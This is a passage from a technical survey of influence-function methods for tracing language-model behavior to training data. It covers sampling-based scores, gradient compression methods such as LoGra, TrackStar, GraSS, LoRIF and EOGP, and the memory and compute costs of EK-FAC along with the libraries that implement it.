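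Kreer and colleagues did not retrain the larger Pythia models, so the timing results do not measure accuracy at that size. When they traced a statement about an assistant's objectives through Pythia-2.8B, neither method's top sequences were easy to interpret. Their conference slides list as limitations a model size of about 3 billion parameters, a scale of 50 million tokens and the choice of settings.

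Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied a closely related covariance to a larger model, a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma 2. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and this one favored long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on a benchmark, reweighted the pairs to reduce the bias, and retrained the model. As intended, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on cases where style pointed to the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on cases where style pointed to the right one. This is good evidence that the covariances can guide retraining, but the experiment measured the combined effect of reweighting many pairs, not the accuracy of individual scores.

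### What the samples measure when the Hessian is singular

When the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the covariance is still finite with a suitable pull, but it can differ from the damped classical score. For example, the training loss $J=\theta^4$ with a single parameter $\theta$ has a zero Hessian at its minimum. If $f$ and $L_m$ both equal $\theta$, adding weight $\epsilon$ to $L_m$ moves the minimum from 0 to $-(\epsilon/4)^{1/3}$. The size of this shift is 13.6 times $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon=0.01$ but only 2.9 times $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon=0.1$, so the response is not proportional to $\epsilon$.

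With damping of 0.01, the classical score has magnitude 100, set entirely by the damping. Sampling with $\tau=100$ and $\gamma=1$ implies the same damping but gives about 3.3, because the samples reach far enough from the minimum for the rising loss to limit their spread. When $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are both 10,000 times larger, the samples stay closer to the minimum and the result is about 90. The sampled score therefore measures how an average over a neighborhood responds, and it approaches the damped classical score as the neighborhood shrinks.

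A similar difference arises without a singular Hessian if the query and the training loss are curved. For a Gaussian distribution of samples, the next term in the score is

$$-\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_q(H+\lambda I)^{-1}H_m(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big),$$

where $H_q$ and $H_m$ are the Hessians of the query and of the example's loss. This term can be nonzero even for an example that the model fits perfectly, whose gradient and classical score are both zero. Kreer and colleagues call their score a higher-order generalization of the classical one. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether these extra terms or approximation errors explain its advantage on small sets of CIFAR-10 images.

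For the score to describe the trained model, the samples must also stay where the model behaves much as it did after training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that they often don't. On Pythia-1B, at the usual pull strength, SGLD moved each weight by several times its own magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the pull alone determined the samples.

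In that second case, the samples spread equally in every direction and the score reduces to a gradient dot product with added sampling noise. This may have happened on Pythia-14M, where the implied damping was 62.5 and sampling did worse than the dot product. Raising $\tau$ along with $\gamma$ would preserve the effect of the curvature, but $\tau$ also multiplies the noise in the minibatch gradients, so sampling would need larger batches or more, smaller steps.

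The covariance is also defined at checkpoints where training has not reached a minimum. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* used this to follow influence during training in a two-layer linear network that learned to classify animals and plants. An example could improve the model's prediction on another example early in training and worsen it later. Leave-one-out retraining showed the same changes of sign. The damped classical score did too, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage for sampling. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used sampling as a second check on an EK-FAC result. Both methods gave training responses higher scores after they were rewritten to encourage a language model to decline unanswerable questions.

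At such checkpoints, the samples drift toward lower loss and no longer center on the trained parameters. The PBRF avoids this drift, but like the sampled score, it doesn't measure the effect of retraining from scratch. Kreer and colleagues expect their scores to predict retraining to the extent that stochastic gradient training resembles sampling from a Bayesian posterior. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead connect the classical formula to distributions of trained models by deriving it as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training. Their derivation doesn't assume a convex loss, so the classical score can have a meaning even when there is no unique minimum.

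## Storing and compressing training gradients

Once K-FAC or EK-FAC has made the inverse fast to apply, most of the remaining work goes into the training gradients. Heo and colleagues point out that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at half precision (two bytes per number), so storing many of them uncompressed is impractical. Recomputing them for each new query is expensive. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that one pass over a large language model's training data often costs more than $1 million.

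A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one computation can serve many queries. If all the queries are known in advance, a program can compute each gradient once, score it against every query and discard it. If new queries will arrive later, the program has to save some form of each gradient. Grosse and colleagues note that reading a full gradient from disk takes longer than recomputing it, so storing gradients is useful only if they are compressed.

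### Streaming the data past a batch of queries

To score each training gradient against many queries at once, the program has to keep every query's IHVP in memory. Each IHVP is as large as the model, so only a few would fit. Grosse and colleagues compress the IHVPs by using the low rank of query gradients. In each layer, the query gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query.

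K-FAC's inverse preserves this rank because it only multiplies the gradient matrix by another matrix on each side. EK-FAC also divides entry by entry, which can raise the rank. Grosse and colleagues found that rank-32 approximations of the IHVPs caused negligible error in the scores of their 52-billion-parameter model. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, a rank-32 approximation requires storing about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

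The low-rank form also makes scoring simpler. If a layer's IHVP is approximately $XY^\top$, where $X$ and $Y$ have 32 columns each, its dot product with the training gradient $\sum_t\delta_ta_t^\top$ is

$$\sum_t (X^\top\delta_t)\cdot(Y^\top a_t).$$

The program can compute this from the activations and output gradients without forming the full training gradient. But a query added after the run needs another pass over the data.

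### Filtering by shared words

Grosse and colleagues also tried computing gradients for only 10,000 sequences per query, chosen with TF-IDF, a standard text-search technique that gives more weight to rare words. Their version checks only whether a token appears in a sequence, not how often, so a sequence's score is a sum over the query tokens that it contains:

$$\sum_{t\ \text{shared}}\log\left(\frac{C-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right).$$

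$C$ is the number of sequences, and $n_t$ is the number that contain token $t$. With 10 million sequences, a shared token that appears in half of them adds 0.7 to the score, and one that appears in only ten sequences adds 13.8.

The filter saves a lot of computation but biases the results. If two queries have different influential sequences, the cause could be the model or the filter. The filter also hides the cases that Grosse and colleagues most wanted to find, where a model generalizes between texts that share an idea but few words, so they used query batching when they wanted an unfiltered search.

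### Compressing before inverting

Most gradient stores compress the gradients first and then build a curvature matrix from the compressed gradients, as TRAK does. With a compression matrix $P$ that has $k$ rows, the score's magnitude is

$$(Pg_q)^\top(PGP^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}(Pg_m).$$

If the rows of $P$ are orthonormal, this is the exact damped score for a model whose parameters can move only along those $k$ directions. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out in *GraSS* that the compressed matrix loses any curvature linking the retained directions to the others.

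In the two-parameter example, suppose we store only each gradient's component along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. If the query and training gradients are both $(1,1)$, their dot product is still 2. But the parameters can move only along that direction, where the curvature is 5.05. With damping of 0.1, the score's magnitude is therefore $2/5.15\approx0.39$ instead of 5.10.

### LoGra's two-sided projection

For 8 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions, Choe and colleagues calculate that a dense random projection matrix would take 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, needs only about 1 GB because it projects the two sides of each layer's gradient separately:

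$$P_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_t\delta_ta_t^\top\Big)P_{\text{in}}^\top=\sum_t(P_{\text{out}}\delta_t)(P_{\text{in}}a_t)^\top.$$

With 64 rows in each projection matrix, this gives a 64 by 64 matrix, or 4,096 numbers per layer. The program can compute the right-hand side by projecting the activations and output gradients first, without ever forming the full gradient.

The compressed gradient is exactly the gradient with respect to a 64 by 64 matrix $Z$, set to zero and placed between the two projections so that the layer's weights become $W+P_{\text{out}}^\top ZP_{\text{in}}$. Because $Z$ is zero, adding it doesn't change the model's behavior. Ordinary training software can therefore compute the compressed gradient by adding $Z$ as a small module, similar to a LoRA adapter.

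LoGra builds each layer's curvature matrix directly from the compressed gradients. With 4,096 dimensions and four bytes per entry, each matrix takes 67 megabytes. Unlike K-FAC, LoGra doesn't assume that activations and output gradients are independent, so it avoids the error from that assumption. However, it loses all gradient information outside the retained directions.

Choe and colleagues compared random projections with projections built from the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors. The eigenvector projections did better on two image classifiers but relatively poorly on GPT-2. They suggest that their K-FAC fit, which ignored the sharing of weights across tokens, may have picked the wrong directions for a transformer. For their larger language models, they used random projections.

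In retraining tests on the three small models, LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the gradient dot product, representation similarity, and TRAK where it was available. Choe and colleagues then stored gradients for Llama3-8B-Instruct on a billion tokens of web text. These took up 3.5 terabytes, or about 3.5 KB per token, and disk space rather than computing time limited how many they could store. They had no retraining results for this model, only examples in which the highest-ranked text resembled the model's output in topic or style.

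Ranking training examples by plain influence scores often puts unusual texts with very large gradients at the top. To prevent this, Choe and colleagues normalized each score using the training example's self-influence. The normalized scores rank examples by their effect on the query relative to their effect on the model as a whole.

### TrackStar's corrections

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built a store for an entire pretraining dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, represents each example by the vector

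$$\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert},\qquad \phi=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{\nabla L}{\sqrt{\nu}},$$

and the score is the dot product of the query's vector with the training example's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt\nu$, where $\nu$ is the optimizer's running estimate of that parameter's mean squared gradient.
2. Compress the result with a two-sided projection like LoGra's.
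3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients.
4. Scale the vector to length 1.

For the projection, Chang and colleagues group the model's 32 layers into eight blocks of four and separate attention weights from MLP weights. Each of the 16 resulting groups gets 4,096 dimensions, for a total of 65,536, and its own block of $R$. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes, about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. Adding dimensions was still improving accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model when they ran out of memory.

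The matrix $R$ has an unusual feature. Many queries in a test share a template, such as "is located in the following country", and the highest-ranked texts tended to match the template instead of the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore mix second moments from the queries into $R$:

$$R=\omega R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\omega)R_{\text{train}}.$$

The value of $\omega$, 0.90 or 0.99, was chosen to reduce the weight of about the 1,000 strongest directions the queries share. This helps retrieval, but $R$ no longer estimates the curvature of the training loss, and the scores no longer estimate the PBRF's response. A different kind of query also needs a different $R$, although the compressed training gradients can be reused.

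To see which steps mattered, Chang and colleagues ran 5,415 factual queries against 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They measured how high the first sentence stating the fact ranked by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if that sentence always comes first. Their second measure, the tail-patch score, is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer after one training step on each of the top ten sentences, taken separately. BM25 is a word-matching method from the same family as Grosse and colleagues' filter.

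| Method | MRR | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| With unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With unit length and $\nu$ | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With unit length and $R$ | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| With unit length, $\nu$ and $R$ | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (also mixes queries into $R$) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling to unit length brought the largest gain. Adding $\nu$ to a method that already used $R$ changed little, because $R$ is computed from gradients already divided by $\sqrt\nu$ and its inverse undoes that division. If the projection lost no information and $R$ were invertible, the cancellation would be exact and $\nu$ would have no effect before the final scaling.

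BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact, but training on the sentences it found raised the probability of the answer less than half as much. The same was true in a search of all of C4, where the tail-patch score was 2.11% for TrackStar and 0.83% for BM25. This supports the worry that a word-based filter removes influential texts. However, the tail-patch score measures the effect of a single training step, which mostly follows the gradient, so it favors gradient methods and provides little evidence about the accuracy of the inverse.

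*Under the Influence* tested several methods on compressed gradients by training GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the construction or fact.

### GraSS and random subsets of weights

GraSS speeds up compression. It first keeps only a random subset of the gradient's entries. It then gives each remaining entry a random sign and adds it to one of $k$ totals, chosen at random for each entry. The number of operations depends on the size of the subset instead of the size of the model.

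FactGraSS, the version for linear layers, avoids forming the full gradient. It picks 128 of the layer's input activations and 128 of its output gradients, multiplies them to get 16,384 gradient entries, and adds these into 4,096 totals. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, those entries cover 0.02% of the weights. The curvature matrix comes from the compressed gradients, so the score is computed as if all the other weights were frozen.

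Hu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 by retraining it on 50 random halves of a fine-tuning dataset. They tuned the damping separately for each method. The table gives the LDS:

| Numbers stored per layer | LoGra | Random subset only | FactGraSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.119 | 0.103 | 0.113 |
| 1,024 | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.178 |
| 4,096 | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.236 |

Keeping the gradients of 4,096 randomly chosen weights per layer worked as well as projecting the full gradient down to 4,096 numbers. Hu and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this, and the result doesn't hold for every model. On a transformer that generates music, a random subset of 8,192 entries reached an LDS of only 0.147, compared with 0.341 for GraSS and 0.401 for a standard random projection of the same size as the subset.

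GraSS also has a selective version, which learns which entries best preserve the gradient dot products. It gave similar results to the random version on GPT-2. Neither version reduces storage compared with LoGra, since GraSS saves as many numbers at the same dimension. GraSS took about a third as long as LoGra to compress gradients on GPT-2, but on large models, computing the gradients takes longer than compressing them.

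### LoRIF's low-rank factors

*LoRIF* starts with LoGra's projected gradient matrix for each layer but stores only a low-rank approximation, $uv^\top$, which makes much larger projections practical. In the example layer, dividing both dimensions by 16 gives a projected matrix of 1,024 by 256, or 262,144 entries. A rank-1 approximation of it takes 1,280 numbers, less than a third of the 4,096 that LoGra stores for a 64 by 64 matrix.

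A full curvature matrix for 262,144 dimensions would take 275 GB at four bytes per entry. LoRIF therefore finds the leading directions of the compressed training gradients with a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) and gives all other directions a weight of $1/\lambda$. With 256 leading directions, it stores only about 270 MB for the layer.

The rank-1 approximation is crude. On the language model OLMo-3-7B, it captured 39% of the projected gradients' squared length in attention layers and 31% in MLP layers. On Apertus-70B, the figures were 74% and 55%. The method still works because, for a given amount of storage, a larger projection improves the scores more than a higher rank does.

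The paper tested this on GPT-2 with about 233,000 training sequences:

| Method | Each side divided by | Rank | LDS | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 32 | Full | 0.137 | 35.9 GiB |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 GiB |
| LoGra | 16 | Full | 0.214 | 143.7 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 GiB |
| LoGra | 8 | Full | 0.312 | 574.9 GiB |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511.0 GiB |

At the two smaller sizes, LoRIF matched LoGra with about a ninth of the storage. It needed rank 32 and nearly as much storage as LoGra to clearly outperform it. EK-FAC scored 0.394 on the same test but had to recompute the training gradients. Storing the full projected gradients, with the largest projection and 4,096 leading directions, gave an LDS of 0.353, so most of the loss at rank 1 came from the low-rank factors and little came from the SVD.

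LoRIF also used larger damping than LoGra. It used a tenth of the average of the leading eigenvalues, while LoGra used a tenth of the average of all eigenvalues, so some of the difference in LDS may come from damping. In the paper's leave-one-out experiment with 50 examples, the rank correlation with retraining averaged 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

For the larger models, the paper computed the tail-patch score by taking one training step on all of the top examples together. On OLMo-3-7B with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoGra scored 0.55% using a 1,639 GiB store, while LoRIF scored 0.50% using 81 GiB and 0.99% using 647 GiB. On Apertus-70B with 3.8 million examples, LoGra scored 0.18% using 1,815 GiB and LoRIF scored 0.39% using 1,335 GiB.

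### EOGP and the best directions for unknown queries

LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF mostly choose at random which parts of a gradient to keep. Heo and colleagues asked which $k$ numbers would best preserve influence scores when future queries are unknown. Their method, EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), approximates the answer.

Let $K=G+\lambda I$ be the damped curvature matrix. Suppose the store keeps the $k$ numbers $E^\top g_i$ for each training gradient, and a second matrix $M$ converts them back to full length, so that $q^\top ME^\top g_i$ estimates $q^\top K^{-1}g_i$ for a query gradient $q$. The error grows with the size of the query gradient, so a worst case exists only if that size is limited. Heo and colleagues allow every query with $q^\top K^{-1}q\le1$, which caps the query's influence on itself, and minimize

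$$\frac1N\sum_i\ \max_{q^\top K^{-1}q\le1}\Big(q^\top\big(K^{-1}-ME^\top\big)g_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the squared error for the worst query, averaged over training examples. Multiplying both gradients by $K^{-1/2}$, which Heo and colleagues call half-whitening, simplifies the problem. Let $t_i=K^{-1/2}g_i$ and $\tilde q=K^{-1/2}q$. The exact value is now the dot product $\tilde q^\top t_i$, and the limit on the query becomes $\lVert\tilde q\rVert\le1$. If $\hat t_i$ is the version of $t_i$ recovered from the store, the error is $\tilde q^\top(t_i-\hat t_i)$.

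The worst query points along the missing part, $t_i-\hat t_i$, so its squared error is $\lVert t_i-\hat t_i\rVert^2$. The objective is therefore the average squared distance between the half-whitened gradients and their reconstructions. Principal component analysis (PCA) without mean subtraction minimizes this distance. It stores each $t_i$'s components along the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\frac1N\sum_it_it_i^\top$, and the remaining error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. These directions are also best on average for queries whose gradients have the same second moments as the training gradients.

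This guarantee doesn't cover every pair of examples. In the two-parameter example, if the mean squared components of the training gradients along the axes match the curvatures, PCA with one direction keeps the steep axis. As with the earlier low-rank truncation, this loses 34% of the average self-influence but 98% of the score when both gradients are $(1,1)$. The squared component of such a training gradient along the flat axis is ten times the typical value, and the query's self-influence is 5.1 times the limit.

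### The two stages of EOGP

Running PCA on full gradients is impractical for a large model, so EOGP compresses each linear layer's gradients in two stages. The first stage half-whitens each gradient by dividing its components along EK-FAC's eigenvectors by $\sqrt{\Lambda+\lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ contains the measured eigenvalues. It then keeps the $m$ components with the largest eigenvalues. For OLMo 2, a family of open language models, $m$ was 262,144 per layer.

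EOGP's selection is more flexible than that of LoGra's eigenvector version, which keeps every combination of the 64 leading input eigenvectors and the 64 leading output eigenvectors. LoGra would drop the combination of the first input eigenvector and the 65th output eigenvector, but EOGP would keep it because its eigenvalue can be much larger than that of the combination of the two 64th eigenvectors.

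The second stage runs PCA on the $m$ retained components to find the final $k$ directions. For OLMo 2, Heo and colleagues fitted the PCA on 10,000 conversations from the fine-tuning data. To avoid building an $m$ by $m$ matrix, they used the 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of dot products between examples. With 10,000 examples, PCA can find at most 10,000 useful directions per layer. Their variant, EOGP-R, replaces PCA with a fast random projection. It needs no large matrix, so it suits larger values of $k$.

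PCA corrects for errors in EK-FAC's eigenvectors. In the earlier two-input example, EK-FAC kept the true block's diagonal entries, 4 and 1, but dropped the off-diagonal 2s. If the training gradients have the true block as their second moment, then after half-whitening with damping of 1, their mean squares along EK-FAC's axes are 0.8 and 0.5. Keeping only the first axis loses 38% of the total. But the original gradients are all multiples of $(2,1)$, so the half-whitened gradients also lie along a single direction, which PCA can find and keep without loss.

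PCA improves the compression but not the inverse. EOGP's half-whitening still uses EK-FAC's matrix, so even with no compression error, EOGP can only reproduce EK-FAC's scores. In that example, both methods make the score three times too large.

### One bit per number

EOGP then stores only the sign of each of the $k$ numbers, plus one scale per layer equal to their average magnitude. For example, $(3,-1,2,-2)$ becomes $(+,-,+,-)$ with a scale of 2, which decodes to $(2,-2,2,-2)$. Using the average magnitude as the scale minimizes the squared error for those signs. EOGP keeps the query's numbers at full precision.

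If the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean zero, keeping only their signs and scale preserves about 64% of the squared length. The same space can then hold almost 16 times as many numbers as at half precision. On OLMo 2 7B, with the same number of directions, the top-ranked examples from one-bit and half-precision storage matched those from EK-FAC about equally well.

One-bit storage works less well with other methods. On GPT-2, Heo and colleagues compared one-bit scores with half-precision scores from the same method. At a one-bit budget of 96 KB per example, the median correlation between the two was 0.92 for EOGP, 0.82 for LoRIF, 0.09 for LoGra with random projections and −0.21 for GraSS. A likely reason is that EOGP applies its half of the inverse before rounding, which makes the numbers more similar in size. LoGra and GraSS round first, and the inverse can then greatly magnify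 the rounding errors in flat directions.

The table gives the storage per example on OLMo 2 with 2,048 directions per layer:

| Model | Full gradient at half precision | EOGP |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.1 GB | 28.9 KB |
| 7B | 13.0 GB | 57.8 KB |
| 13B | 25.4 GB | 72.2 KB |
| 32B | 62.4 GB | 115.6 KB |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the compressed gradient is about 540,000 times smaller than the full gradient. This ratio leaves out the PCA matrices that all the examples share, which take 481 GB. They take up more space than the compressed gradients until the store holds more than about 4 million examples. Using 256 directions per layer reduces the matrices to 60 GB.

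### Retraining on GPT-2 and agreement with EK-FAC on OLMo 2

Heo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2 and compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at five storage budgets, from 12 to 1,536 KB per example. A full gradient takes 162 MB. They measured the LDS with models retrained on 100 random halves of the data. With 96 KB per example, EOGP had a higher LDS than any other compression method with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients.

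In a second test, they removed the 50 to 300 training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for a set of validation texts, then retrained the model with five random seeds. Removing EOGP's choices raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) on those texts more than removing the other compression methods' choices did. Both tests compare predictions with actual retraining, so they are the strongest evidence for EOGP, but GPT-2 has only 124 million parameters.

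Repeatedly retraining the OLMo 2 models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues instead measured how closely each method's rankings matched those of uncompressed EK-FAC, using 100 queries and 1,000 candidate training examples. EOGP agreed with EK-FAC better than the other methods did at the same storage size, and its advantage was largest at small sizes. With less than 16 KB per example, it remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. On the 32-billion-parameter model, agreement was still rising at the largest storage size tested.

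These results show how well the compression preserves EK-FAC's rankings, not how well the scores predict retraining. Heo and colleagues defend measuring agreement with EK-FAC by citing their GPT-2 results. Across 28 combinations of method and budget, the LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement on EK-FAC's top 20 examples and 0.84 with agreement on the whole ranking.

But the measure favors EOGP, which uses EK-FAC's curvature and should approach EK-FAC's scores as the store grows. LoGra estimates curvature from its compressed gradients, so it can disagree with EK-FAC even where its own estimate is better. To check whether the shared curvature explained EOGP's advantage, Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC half-whitening before projection on the 7-billion-parameter model. Both remained well behind EOGP and generally did worse than their original versions. The choice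 of projection directions therefore matters too, at least for reproducing EK-FAC's rankings among 1,000 candidates. A real store may hold millions of candidates, which makes the top 20 much harder to pick out.

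## Memory and computing time on models with billions of parameters

EOGP and the other compression methods shrink the training gradients, but a program that uses full EK-FAC must first fit the curvature factors and hold them in memory. In most transformer layers, these factors take up several times as much memory as the weights, which limits the size of the model even when there is little training data to score. Splitting the factors across processors gets around this limit without changing the scores. The other two ways, setting some of the factors' entries to zero and compressing each layer's gradients before fitting any curvature, change the scores.

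### One EK-FAC job from start to finish

Take the layer from the earlier examples, with $M=4{,}096$ inputs, $P=16{,}384$ outputs and 67 million weights. An EK-FAC job has five stages:

| Stage | Held for this layer | Numbers held | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the factors | $A$ and $S$ | 285 million | Once per model |
| Decompose them | $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, which replace $A$ and $S$ | 285 million | Once per model |
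| Fit the eigenvalues | $Q_A$, $Q_S$ and $\Lambda$ | 352 million | Once per model |
| Precondition the queries (compute their IHVPs) | The same, plus one query gradient | 419 million | Once per query |
| Score the training examples | A rank-32 IHVP for each query | 0.66 million per query | Once per example for each batch of queries |

Fitting the factors takes a forward and a backward pass over a sample of the training data. For each token, the program adds $aa^\top$ and $\delta\delta^\top$ to running sums, which takes $M^2+P^2$ multiplications. The two passes through the layer take about $3MP$, so in this layer the sums need 1.4 times as much computation as the passes. Because $A$ and $S$ are averages, each processor can handle a share of the sample, and the program combines the results at the end.

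Decomposing the factors takes on the order of $M^3+P^3$ operations. Different processors can work on different layers, but a standard eigenvector routine needs a whole factor in one processor's memory. Here the larger factor, $S$, takes 1.1 GB at four bytes per number. The widest layers of Qwen1.5-110B, an open language model with 110 billion parameters, have 49,152 units on one side, so one factor takes 9.7 GB, not counting the routine's working memory.

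To fit the eigenvalues, the program makes a second pass and expresses each example's gradient in the coordinates of the eigenvectors. With 512 tokens, this takes about 180 billion multiplications if the program rotates each token's activations and output gradients before combining them, compared with 1.4 trillion if it builds the full gradient first and then rotates it.

The program preconditions a few queries at a time and compresses each IHVP to rank 32, as Grosse and colleagues did. Once it has computed all the IHVPs, it can free the memory that held the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

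Scoring is also easy to split across GPUs. In *Bergson*, which describes an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out that separate groups of GPUs can each process part of the dataset without exchanging data. But scoring usually remains the longest stage. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) had to estimate more than 300 billion curvature values for their models, and computing the documents' gradients was still the bottleneck. They fitted the curvature on 100,000 documents and scored 5 million.

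### Why the factors outgrow the model

Grosse and colleagues give the memory that EK-FAC adds to a layer, relative to the layer's own parameters:

$$\frac{M^2+P^2+MP}{MP}=\frac{M}{P}+\frac{P}{M}+1.$$

When one side is four times as wide as the other, as in the example, the ratio is $0.25+4+1=5.25$, where the 4 comes from the eigenvectors of the wider side. The ratio is smallest for a square layer, where it is 3. In bytes it can be twice as large, because programs often store weights at two bytes per number and curvature at four.

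The same formula gives totals for whole models. The table applies it to all the linear layers in the attention and MLP blocks of the Qwen family, with weights at two bytes and EK-FAC at four:

| Model | All weights | Full EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 GB | 160 GB |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 GB | 209 GB |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65 GB | 773 GB |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 145 GB | 1,314 GB |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 222 GB | 2,948 GB |

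EK-FAC's memory use depends on the shape of the layers as well as their number. It needs only about 30% more memory on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion-parameter one, because the larger model's MLP weight matrices are 2.7 times as long on one side as on the other, compared with 5.3 times in the smaller model.

Real programs need more memory than these totals because they also hold the model, gradients and temporary copies. In *dattri-LLM*, which presents a newer library, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured about 440 GB in total across four GPUs when they ran Bergson's EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model.

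### Extra blocks within a layer

The two-block split that Grosse and colleagues used on their 52-billion-parameter model halves each factor's storage and cuts the work of decomposing it to a quarter. For the 4-to-1 layer, the overhead falls from 5.25 to 3.125 entries per weight, and four blocks would bring it to 2.06. It can't fall below 1 with any number of blocks, because $\Lambda$ still needs one entry per weight.

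The blocks remove any correlation between units in different halves. Suppose two inputs each have a mean square of 1, the average of their product is 0.9, and the output factor is 1. The curvature is 1.9 when their weights move together and 0.1 when they move in opposite directions. If the inputs fall in different halves, EK-FAC assigns a curvature of 1 to both directions. With damping of 0.1, the weight of the low-curvature direction in the inverse then drops from 5 to 0.91. Which correlations are lost is largely a matter of chance, because an MLP's hidden units are numbered arbitrarily.

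Grosse and colleagues found a slight loss of accuracy on their 810-million-parameter model, but they tested only five queries. A larger model has wider layers, so it has more pairs of units in different halves.

### Factorized and materialized gradients

The training gradients also take up memory, and a program can store a linear layer's gradient exactly in two ways. For an example with $T$ tokens, the gradient is $\sum_t\delta_ta_t^\top$. The program can compute this sum and store the resulting matrix, which Liu and colleagues call the materialized form, or store the activations $a_t$ and output gradients $\delta_t$ separately, which they call the factorized form.

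The factorized form takes $T(M+P)$ numbers and the materialized form takes $MP$, so factors are smaller when

$$T<\frac{MP}{M+P}.$$

For the example layer, the limit is about 3,277 tokens. A 512-token example takes 10.5 million numbers as factors and 67 million as a matrix. If random projections reduce each side to 64 dimensions, the limit falls to 32 tokens, and the same example takes 65,536 numbers as factors but 4,096 as a matrix.

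Computing time depends on how many gradients the program compares. The dot product of two factorized gradients is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s}(a_t^\top a'_s)(\delta_t^\top\delta'_s),$$

where the primes mark the second example. This pairs every token of one example with every token of the other and takes about $T^2(M+P)$ multiplications. A materialized gradient takes $T\,MP$ multiplications to build, but each comparison afterwards takes only $MP$. For the example layer, the totals in trillions of multiplications are:

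| Tokens per example | Training examples × queries | Factorized | Materialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 × 1 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 512 | 8 × 8 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 512 | 64 × 64 | 22 | 4.7 |
| 2,048 | 8 × 8 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

Factors work better for short texts and small batches. Matrices become the better choice as batches grow, because each matrix is built once and reused in many comparisons, and as texts get longer, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length.

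The dattri-LLM software estimates both totals for each layer and operation, then uses the form with the lower total. Liu and colleagues tested this on gradient dot products for Pythia-410M, with a batch size of 8 and one query. The automatic choice was never more than about 3% slower than the better fixed choice. Always building matrices took 16% to 50% longer for texts of 32 to 512 tokens, while always using factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens. At 32 tokens, building matrices also raised peak memory to 4.8 times that of the automatic choice.

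When the model's weights are fixed, skipping the weight gradient that an ordinary backward pass computes for the whole batch also saves time, since attribution never uses it. dattri-LLM's runs took 7% to 19% longer when they included this step.

### Four software libraries

Kronfluence, LogIX, Bergson and dattri-LLM all compute influence scores for language models, but they divide the work across GPUs differently. The simplest way is to put a full copy of the model on each GPU and give each one different examples. LogIX works only this way, so the model has to fit on a single GPU. In Liu and colleagues' tests on H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory, LogIX could run a 32-billion-parameter model but not a 72-billion-parameter one, whose weights alone take 145 GB at two bytes per parameter.

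The other three libraries can also shard a model, meaning each GPU stores one slice of the weights and fetches the others as needed. Bergson shards the curvature factors too.

| Library | Shards the model | Saves training gradients for reuse | Supported layers | Largest EK-FAC run reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | Yes | No | Linear, 2D convolution | 14B, full factors |
| LogIX | No | Yes | Linear layers in these tests | 32B, 64 × 64 projection |
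| Bergson (June 2026) | Yes | Yes | Linear | 14B, full factors |
| dattri-LLM (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Linear, convolution, embedding, normalization | 110B, 64 × 64 projection |

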